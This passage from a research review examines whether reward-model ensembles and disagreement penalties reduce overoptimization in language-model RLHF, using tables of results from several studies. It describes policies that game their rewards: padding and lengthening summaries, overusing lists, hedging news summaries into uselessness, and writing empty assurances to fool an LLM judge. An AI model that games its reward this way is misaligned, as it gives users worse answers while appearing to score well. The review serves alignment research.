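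When the recorded behaviour is poor, a policy that stays close to it will get a poor return, so it has more to gain from actions that the ensemble is unsure about. Averaging over possible worlds suits this case if the policy can notice and recover from its mistakes. Where a single failure is unacceptable, the paper itself recommends putting the penalty back. Benchmark scores aren't enough to decide whether to use the penalty, because a simulated robot that falls can start again in the next episode.

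## How much overoptimization do reward-model ensembles prevent in simulated tests?

In the main simulated tests with language models, ensembles with a disagreement penalty removed most or all of the visible overoptimization. Averaging the same reward models without the penalty worked nearly as well in best-of-n sampling, but the penalty helped more in policy-gradient training. These tests used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they cannot detect that model's own mistakes.

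### A reward model in place of people

Researchers can check any policy for a simulated robot in the real simulator, but they have no equivalent for a language model, and asking people to judge enough answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore treated one large reward model, the gold reward model, as the truth.

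Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers from the starting policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Overoptimization appears as a fall in the gold score after a peak.

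Simple curves fit the gold score well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Then

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad \text{policy gradient:}\; R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly it bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The policy-gradient curve cannot be accurate very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

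The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The policy-gradient curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The position of this peak is sensitive to small changes in $b$. With $a=1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20.

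Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more training data also gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the policy-gradient curve also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

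### Why noise alone cannot produce the fall

Gao and colleagues separate two kinds of error in a reward model. Suppose first that the learned score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. An answer with learned score $\hat x$ then has an expected gold score of

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)} .$$

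This is the optimizer's curse again, since the gold score is lower than the learned score. But under this effect the gold score still rises with the learned score, so it can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

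An ensemble can act on both kinds of error. Averaging reduces the part of the noise that differs between members, which raises the gold score even when optimization was not lowering it. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ have equal variances and the noise is independent between members. Choosing the best of $n$ answers by one model's score gives, on average, 0.71 times the gold score of perfect selection. Using the mean of five models raises this factor to 0.91, an improvement of 29% at every $n$. The gold score never falls as $n$ grows in either case, so none of this improvement comes from preventing overoptimization.

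A better final score is therefore different from less overoptimization. The amount prevented is the reduction in the fall of the gold score from its peak, compared at the same amount of optimization. As a share,

$$\text{share prevented}=1-\frac{\text{fall with the ensemble}}{\text{fall with a single model}} .$$

In an invented example, a best-of-n curve with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ has a gold score that peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples and drops to 0.80 by 12,500. If the gold score with an ensemble peaks at 1.2 and ends at 1.1, the fall shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, so the ensemble prevents half of it. If the ensemble raises the whole curve by 38%, the gold score also ends at 1.1, but the fall grows to 0.28.

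### Stopping early, and the limit set by the data

A policy can also avoid the fall in gold score by staying closer to the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this was the only effect of a KL penalty. Policies that reached the same KL divergence had the same gold score whatever the penalty, so adding a penalty was like stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

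To justify its extra computation, an ensemble has to give a higher gold score than a single reward model at the same KL divergence. This is easy to check with best-of-n sampling, because the number of samples alone determines the KL divergence. The comparison is harder in policy-gradient training, where a policy trained on a penalized reward may also move away from its starting point more slowly.

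How far a policy can usefully go depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit in a simplified model, where answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward is at most

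$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 17%. A formula of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

The limit applies to any method that learns only from those comparisons. An ensemble trained on them could bring a policy closer to the limit but could not raise the limit. In the simplified model, comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize to new answers, so the exact limit doesn't apply to them.

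### The first ensembles for language models

Coste and colleagues say they were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models trained from human feedback. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' design from open models, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In the main experiments, each ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters, which trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the random seed.

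People who label the same pair of answers agree only about 60 to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the gold model's labels in half of the experiments. They compared the average result of using each of the five reward models alone with the results of using the mean of their scores and two conservative rules, the minimum score and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

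In best-of-n sampling, neither conservative rule showed overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. Averaging the ensemble's rewards also prevented it with clean labels, but not entirely with noisy ones. All the ensemble rules finished with better performance than the single models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%).

Those percentages describe the final gold score, not how far it fell during optimization. Coste and colleagues show the falls only in graphs, without numbers. They report that the conservative rules prevented all of the overoptimization from best-of-n, but with clean labels there was little to prevent. They explain in an appendix that they used noisy labels when reproducing Gao and colleagues' results because overoptimization was otherwise hard to observe with the number of samples they could feasibly draw. The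 30% gain with clean labels therefore probably came more from averaging than from preventing overoptimization.

A percentage gain in a reward score also depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which avoid this problem. The win rate is how often the gold model scores the ensemble's answer above a single model's answer to the same prompt, so 50% means no improvement.

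### What the penalty adds to the average

The win rates show the effect of the penalty separately from that of averaging. All results below use noisy labels, and the penalized rule uses $\lambda=0.5$.

| Method | Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
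| Policy gradient | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Policy gradient | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, the penalty raises the win rate by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points over the mean. With the 44-million-parameter models, the minimum reached a win rate of 58.3%, also almost the same as the mean. The mean overoptimized in that experiment and the conservative rules did not, but this hardly affected how often the final answers won.

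In policy-gradient training, the penalty adds 7 to 8 percentage points to the win rate, and with the smallest reward models the ensemble mean is barely better than a single model. Win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model was the opponent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The penalty plausibly matters more in policy-gradient training because the policy can change until it regularly writes answers that one faulty member overrates, while best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes.

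The disagreement within the ensemble fits this explanation. When the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward, the variance among the members almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a penalty weight of 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. But low variance doesn't rule out an error that all five members share.

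### Removing the fall in policy-gradient training

Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization in policy-gradient training but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large (0.2), which reduced performance considerably.

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the initial policy. With an ensemble, Coste and colleagues could make that penalty much smaller without the gold score falling again, which is the strongest evidence in the study that an ensemble does more than stop training early. They also extended training with the small KL penalty from 3,000 steps to 10,000, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable. They infer that performance would stay close to its best however far one optimizes. Ten thousand steps with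 a small policy can't establish that, particularly since the KL penalty itself limits how far the policy moves.

Ensembles still helped with 35% of the labels reversed, with larger reward models, or with more data. Most reasonable penalty weights worked about equally well, whereas in offline reinforcement learning the best weights differed widely between datasets. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member helped little.

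Differences among the single reward models help to explain why ensembles worked. In best-of-n sampling with clean labels, the model with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while some models with better losses did. All five had the same architecture, pretraining and data, so the random seed must have determined which of them had the exploitable errors. Those errors were at least partly specific to each model, so an ensemble could detect them.

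### Mistakes that the gold model shares

A simulated test measures error relative to the gold model. Write $h$ for the value people would place on an answer, $g$ for its gold score and $r_j$ for the score from member $j$. The member's error relative to people is

$$r_j-h=(r_j-g)+(g-h).$$

The test measures the ensemble's error relative to the gold model, but not the gold model's own error, which every member learns as if it were correct. If the gold model overrates confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will improve its gold score. The members will agree about the improvement, so a penalty on disagreement won't prevent it.

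Coste and colleagues' sample answers to a prompt about the airport closest to Seattle show that the simulated test may miss factual errors. After policy-gradient training, the policy trained with a single reward model repeated the same claims over and over, a clear case of overoptimization, while the policies trained with conservative rules wrote more varied text. But the four answers obtained with conservative rules, two from each method, put the same airport about 11, 24, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three are wrong. If the gold model doesn't lower the score for a false distance, the test counts such answers as successes.

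Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing the mismatch between labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimization that their design leaves out. They also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are correlated with one another.

The design does include some shared errors. The members are much smaller than the gold model and start from the same pretrained network, so they can all fail to learn the same part of what the gold model rewards. The test penalizes such failures, and the conservative rules still succeeded, which suggests that these particular errors did little damage within the range of optimization tested.

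Random label noise also makes the test easier for an ensemble than human disagreement would, because reversing 25% of the labels at random does not favour any kind of answer. The answer that the gold model scores higher is still labelled as better 75% of the time, so with enough data a reward model would score it $\log 3\approx1.1$ points above the other. With limited data, the reversed labels distort the scores. Averaging reduces the part of this distortion that depends on the random seed, but not the rest, which all five members share because Coste and colleagues gave them the same reversed labels.

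Disagreements among human labellers can systematically favour one kind of answer. If a quarter of labellers always choose the longer answer, their labels bias every ensemble member trained on them towards longer answers. Averaging the members' rewards doesn't remove this bias, and the members may not disagree about it. Ensembles have done less well in tests with human preference data than in simulated tests.

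### Disagreement in small environments with a known reward

A test can avoid the gold model's errors by using a task in which the true reward is known. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this with small grids that an agent must cross. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.1. Trap squares give an observed reward of 4 but are bad under the true reward, so an agent can collect a high observed return by visiting a trap repeatedly.

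The ensemble here consists of five estimates of future return, not of reward models. Three simulated annotators also rate each action. Instead of subtracting the uncertainty, the method divides by it. With the settings used in the experiments, an action's score is

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

where $\mu$ is the ensemble's mean estimate, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement between its members and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement between the annotators. If $\mu$ is 4 and both disagreements are 0.5, the score is 2. Division has a drawback when the estimate is negative. An action with $\mu=-4$ and the same disagreements scores −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

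On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times, and the full method reduced this to about zero. Singha also tested each source of uncertainty separately. Discounting by ensemble disagreement alone left about 4 visits, roughly three quarters fewer than the ordinary agent made, and discounting by annotator disagreement alone left about 9. An ensemble without any discounting made little difference, at about 15 visits.

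The task was easier than it would be in practice because Singha programmed one of the simulated annotators to give noisier ratings in traps than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2. The annotators' disagreement therefore points to the traps by design. It would not reveal a trap that fooled all of them equally.

On the smallest grid, the full method's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent. But −4.0 is exactly the penalty for using all 40 steps allowed in an episode without reaching the goal, which suggests that the agent avoided the traps but wandered until time ran out. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The observed return was 9.1, so the gap between observed and true return should be 13.1, but the paper gives 3.2.

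The headline result is a 93.6% reduction in trap visits on the largest grid, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. Another table in the same paper gives 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size over the same number of episodes. Visits fell in both tables, but the discrepancy makes the size of the effect hard to trust.

Singha also reports results for two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, the ordinary methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounted method stayed near 110. Based on a separately trained reference policy, Singha takes 110 as the return for stable walking and the higher returns as exploits. But Yu and colleagues' policies reached 1,400 to 1,900 on a version of the same robot, so a return of 350 is not obviously a sign of an exploit.

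### Tracking disagreement without penalizing it

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, which gives another way to measure a language model's true performance. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used this to study whether cautious early training protects a policy later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on preference data judged by an AI model, using three settings that varied how closely the policy was held to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models, with a KL penalty, and measured its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

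Sahoo and colleagues' measure of damage was higher for policies whose early training was more cautious, rising from 31 to 43 to 146. Average disagreement within the ensemble also rose, but only from 1.80 to 2.09. They conclude that the most cautious policy was the easiest to lead into exploiting the reward models, and that it exploited them where the ensemble members disagreed.

The evidence for this is weak because the study has one result for each of three settings and no error bars. The paper reports the perfect ordering of the three results as statistically significant, but three numbers fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

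A bigger problem is the measure of overoptimization itself. It divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up the positive differences over training. A positive difference means the learned reward has grown proportionally more than the accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues report that the difference was mostly negative, which under their own definition is the opposite of overoptimization.

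In the least cautious setting, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula includes a small constant of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to avoid division by zero. If the first accuracy measurement was zero, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a difference of about −3 million. The largest change in the results may therefore reflect a policy's improvement at mathematics.

Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that cautious training makes the policy's answers less varied, but their proof shows the reverse, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three settings. Their table also describes the correlation between disagreement and damage, which matters most for an ensemble penalty, only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", without giving numbers.

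The more cautious policies wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data, yet the ensemble members disagreed about those answers slightly more. Lu and colleagues likewise found that, for dynamics models, distance from the data is a poor substitute for disagreement. But the policies in this experiment were trained on the ensemble's mean without a disagreement penalty, so we can't tell from these results how much overoptimization a penalty would have prevented. Repeating the training with the penalty and comparing the raw accuracy curves would measure this directly.

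## What happens when the reward models learn from human preferences?

When people supply the comparisons, an ensemble of reward models still picks better answers than a single model, but it no longer removes overoptimization. Subtracting disagreement from the ensemble's mean score adds little and sometimes makes the result worse. In the main study, policies trained on ensembles also learned behaviors that the members all rewarded, such as padding summaries.

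### Disagreement among members with a shared base

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between language reward models shows where they are wrong. They wanted to use disagreement for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label next. If the models disagree most where they have the most left to learn, labeling those pairs of texts should improve them more than labeling random pairs.

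Gleave and Irving started every ensemble member from a copy of the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main tests. They gave each copy a new random output layer and trained the whole network on people's choices between two summaries of a text. They also used a form of bootstrap in which each comparison counted either double or not at all for a given member, with equal probability. With a budget of 4,096 labels, choosing which pairs to label by ensemble disagreement did not produce significantly more accurate reward models than choosing at random.

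The selection rule might have been at fault, so they also measured directly how well disagreement tracked error. They trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew labels from them to train an ensemble. They could then compute how wrong the ensemble was on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was lowest with three members, at 0.25, and never exceeded 0.36 (about 13% of the variation), even with 42 members. For dynamics models, Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 to 0.82 with their best penalty, although they measured error differently.

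The predicted probabilities were nonetheless well calibrated. When the ensemble gave an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people chose it about 70% of the time. Good calibration on average therefore doesn't mean that disagreement can identify individual mistakes.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained base. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members similar. They suggested pretraining several separate models but did not test this. They also speculated that ensembles with thousands of members might work. Adding members gives a more precise estimate of the spread in their predictions, but the correlation between that estimate and the error is still limited by how well the spread itself tracks the error.

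### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they could build five-member ensembles whose members
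 had different pretraining seeds (pretrain ensembles) or shared one (finetune ensembles).

Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was to summarize news articles without adding anything the article doesn't support. Its reward models learned from labels on whether one text follows from another, not from comparisons.

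Eisenstein and colleagues trained the reward models on human preferences but used two automatic evaluators to grade the final answers. One was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data. They prompted it to choose the better of two answers eight times in each order and took the majority choice.

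The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they matched people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For the assistant, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

The differences appeared once a model had selected the answers. The table shows how much higher one 3-billion-parameter model's best-of-n choice was scored than a random answer, first by that model itself and then by other models.

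| Model that scores the chosen answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 1.96 | 1.51 |
| Models with different pretraining | 1.68 | 1.38 |

On the summaries, models with the same pretraining confirmed 89% of the gain, while models with different pretraining confirmed 76%. A finetune ensemble therefore exposes less than half as much exaggeration as a pretrain ensemble (11% versus 24%). Even the 76% isn't necessarily real, because all 25 models learned from the same comparisons and could overrate the same answers.

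The reward models also often picked different summaries from the same set of 64. Two models with the same pretraining agreed 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining agreed 26% of the time. Policy-gradient training made the models' rankings diverge further, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

These results cast doubt on an earlier check for overoptimization. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one for training and the other for measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models' bases were pretrained on the same data, so the check may have understated overoptimization.

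### How much the ensembles helped

The next table gives best-of-n win rates for the largest reward models. Here the win rate is the share of prompts on which the larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy. The summaries are again the best of 64 samples, and the assistant replies are the best of 32.

| Aggregation rule | Summaries, pretrain ensemble | Summaries, finetune ensemble | Assistant, pretrain ensemble | Assistant, finetune ensemble |
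|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on the summaries and 77.9% on the assistant task. Pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles under every rule, and the plain mean did best in every column. The penalized mean beat the plain mean only in some tests with smaller reward models. With the smallest models, a pretrain ensemble reached 73.1% on the summaries with the penalty and 72.1% without it.

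Larger reward models helped more than ensembles did. Going from 220 million to 770 million parameters raised a single model's win rate on the summaries from 68.5% to 79.2%, while averaging the rewards of a pretrain ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models gave 72.1%. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models reached 85.0%, about the same as a single model with 3 billion parameters.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2 judge the answers chosen by the largest reward models. Ensembles did significantly better than single models on both tasks by this measure. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on the summaries but not on the assistant task.

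These win rates show better selection, but not necessarily less overoptimization. Policy-gradient training gives a more direct measure of overoptimization, because the policies moved much further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several KL penalty weights. If the policy trained with the lightest penalty gets a lower evaluator score than one trained with a heavier penalty, it has overoptimized.

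The evaluator's score fell most with the smallest reward models. The table gives the drop from the score's peak to its value under the lightest KL penalty. The share prevented is relative to the drop with a single model.

| Reward | Summaries: fall | Summaries: share prevented | Assistant: fall | Assistant: share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.39 | – | 1.78 | – |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 0.92 | 34% | 1.46 | 18% |
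| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 0.83 | 40% | 1.35 | 24% |
| Finetune ensemble, median | 1.56 | −13% | 1.34 | 25% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 0.47 | 66% | 0.53 | 70% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 0.71 | 49% | 1.06 | 40% |
| Pretrain ensemble, median | 0.55 | 60% | 0.50 | 72% |

By this measure, averaging a pretrain ensemble prevented about two thirds of the fall, and averaging a finetune ensemble prevented a third or less. The disagreement penalty helped finetune ensembles slightly and made pretrain ensembles worse. This is probably because members with separate pretraining make more independent errors, so averaging alone removes more of the error. The penalty would then mainly lower the scores of good answers on which the members differ.

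These shares are rough because the published scores have no error bars, and policies trained with the same KL penalty weight may not have moved equally far from the initial policy. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the evaluator's score never fell when policies were trained against a pretrain ensemble. But PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimization than those of the evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the true falls were probably larger.

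### Five habits that the ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the answers of policies trained on single reward models of 770 million parameters with those of policies trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble. They found five changes that the ensemble did not prevent.

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly 50% after training on the ensemble.
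- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied more, and their longest overlap with the original post doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The share of news summaries that contained any figures fell rapidly.

The last two habits arise because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong. A reward for factual support gives no credit for being informative, so the ensemble members could all score such summaries correctly and still lead the policy to write useless ones. A disagreement penalty can't correct a reward that leaves out something people want.

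The evidence that the members agreed is weaker for lists than for the other four habits, although Eisenstein and colleagues present all five as shared. Only three of the five single models led to policies that used lists about half the time. The test also used the mean, so a penalty or the minimum might have reduced the number of lists. This objection is weaker for the other habits, which appeared with every member.

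### How a slight preference becomes a shared error

In the Reddit data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected and copied slightly more from the source text. A reward model that learns this pattern fits the data well. But when the policy writes summaries much longer than any in the data, the model may keep rewarding length, because it was trained on no comparisons showing that the extra length no longer helps.

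Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to where ensemble members disagree. Members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad. Far from the data, they can all extrapolate the same pattern in the same direction, and the ensemble then underestimates its uncertainty.

An invented example shows why the penalty does so little. Suppose extra length improves a summary up to 150 characters but adds nothing after that. Five ensemble members, trained on summaries shorter than 150 characters, have learned that each additional 10 characters add 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 to the score. On average, they score a 300-character summary 1.5 points higher than a 150-character one, although it is no better. The standard deviation of the five total gains is only about 0.09, so subtracting it leaves a false gain of 1.4.

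More generally, let $w_j$ be the amount that member $j$ adds per unit of length, with mean $\bar w$ and standard deviation $s_w$ across the ensemble. For $L$ units of extra length, the penalized gain is

$$\bar w L-\lambda s_w L=(\bar w-\lambda s_w)\,L .$$

Disagreement grows with distance from the data, but the false gain grows just as fast, so the penalized score keeps rising with length unless $\lambda$ exceeds $\bar w/s_w$, which is about 16 here. More comparisons of the same kind would usually bring the members' slopes closer together, which would require an even larger $\lambda$.

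Experiments with newer reward models confirm that training can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports a controlled case in which a reward model trained on a filtered preference dataset favoured answers with lists in 51% of comparisons. Adding examples that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the same preference data. They rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature, then compared the models' choices with those of three people per pair. When the feature was jargon or vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. So on average, more than two of the four models were wrong about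 the same pair, despite their different bases and sizes.

The training data gave only weak support for some of these preferences. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. Across the five features tested, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the models' choices.

A preference for lists is less clearly an error. When only one of two answers contained a list, the data favoured that answer 65.5% of the time, and the tested reward models favoured it 89.5% of the time. But they contradicted the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people often liked the lists too. An assistant that writes half its replies as lists may be overusing them, but a general preference for lists isn't simply a mistake by the reward model.

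A slight preference in the data also doesn't explain the tendency to write lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Lists were equally common, at about 8%, among the replies that people preferred and those they rejected. The ensemble's reward models may have learned to reward some other feature that lists share, or acquired their preference for lists in pretraining.

### Errors from the base and errors from the data

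A shared error can come from the base model or from the preference data, and pretraining the models separately removes only errors from the base model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that the data can matter more. It tested which version of an answer a model favoured when only the prefix changed. The base models had different preferences before reward training but similar ones afterwards, so the paper concludes that the bias came mainly from the training.

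Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found longer-lasting differences between reward models built on different base models. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. To isolate the effect of the base model, they then trained reward models on both with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing.

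More data reduced the difference, but largely removing it between models built on Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. All these tests concern single words, so they show that the base model affects the reward model, but not how often it changes which full answer scores higher.

Ensemble members built on the same base model inherit the same biases from it. Using different base models can expose these biases, because the members may then disagree. Training on more preference data weakens the base models' influence, which removes some errors but also makes the members more alike, including in any mistakes they learn from the data.

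### Why the simulated tests looked better

Coste and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement within an ensemble removed the visible overoptimization in their simulated tests. Eisenstein and colleagues did not find this, and several differences in design help explain why.

The labels in the simulated tests contain random errors, which ensembles handle better than the systematic biases of human labellers. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the benefit of ensembles with small reward models trained on a language model's internal representations, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

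The simulated tests also couldn't detect undesirable behavior that the gold model rewarded. The larger reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues used as an evaluator had the same weakness. It gave the policy that doubled the length of its summaries a score of 2.04, the highest of any policy trained with reward models of the same size as its own. A simulated study would have recorded that policy as a success, and the researchers found the problem only because they measured length and copying directly.

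The amount of training may also matter. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during training, which lasted at most 10,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the two preference tasks for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty weight, roughly to convergence. They argue that a policy still in training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence, and it may not have learned the exploits either.

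The two studies' findings on the penalty conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues found that the penalty helped in policy-gradient training with finetune ensembles, mostly of small reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that it helped with finetune ensembles of small models, though it prevented only about six percentage points of the fall. It stopped helping when the ensemble members were pretrained separately, which Coste and colleagues' simulated study did not test.

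### Later tests with newer models

Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Few developers can afford to pretrain five separate base models, so later studies have gone back to a shared base or combined models from different families. The studies below test parts of the earlier findings but don't repeat the comparison between pretrain and finetune ensembles.

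Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings. The ten still gave widely different scores to a plain, correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues used the variance to set the price of moving away from the starting policy, replacing the reward with

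$$\bar R(x,y)-s^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} .$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the ensemble's scores and $s^2$ is their variance. The penalty for making an answer more likely is larger when the ensemble's members disagree about it.

The experiment compared 80 policies trained with this rule against 80 trained with an ordinary KL penalty, using a separate reward model to score them. Results varied less from run to run with the new rule. This makes a bad run less likely, but the experiment didn't measure how far the true reward falls under heavy optimization. If the variance is often above one, the new rule also imposes a larger overall penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which alone could make the results steadier. The supporting theory assumes that the reward model's errors average zero and are independent between answers, which excludes an error that favours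 all long answers.

Tests of ensembles with different base models have so far mostly measured accuracy. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that score answers about images and text. Adding an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. But Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models had nearly identical accuracy and still diverged under optimization, so we can't judge from a benchmark gain how well the ensemble would work as a training reward.

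Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested models from different families under optimization. They used language models as evaluators, rather than reward models trained on preferences, and asked them whether an answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would reply "Yes". Since the problems have known answers, they could measure the true accuracy exactly.

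With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but under much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators, built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

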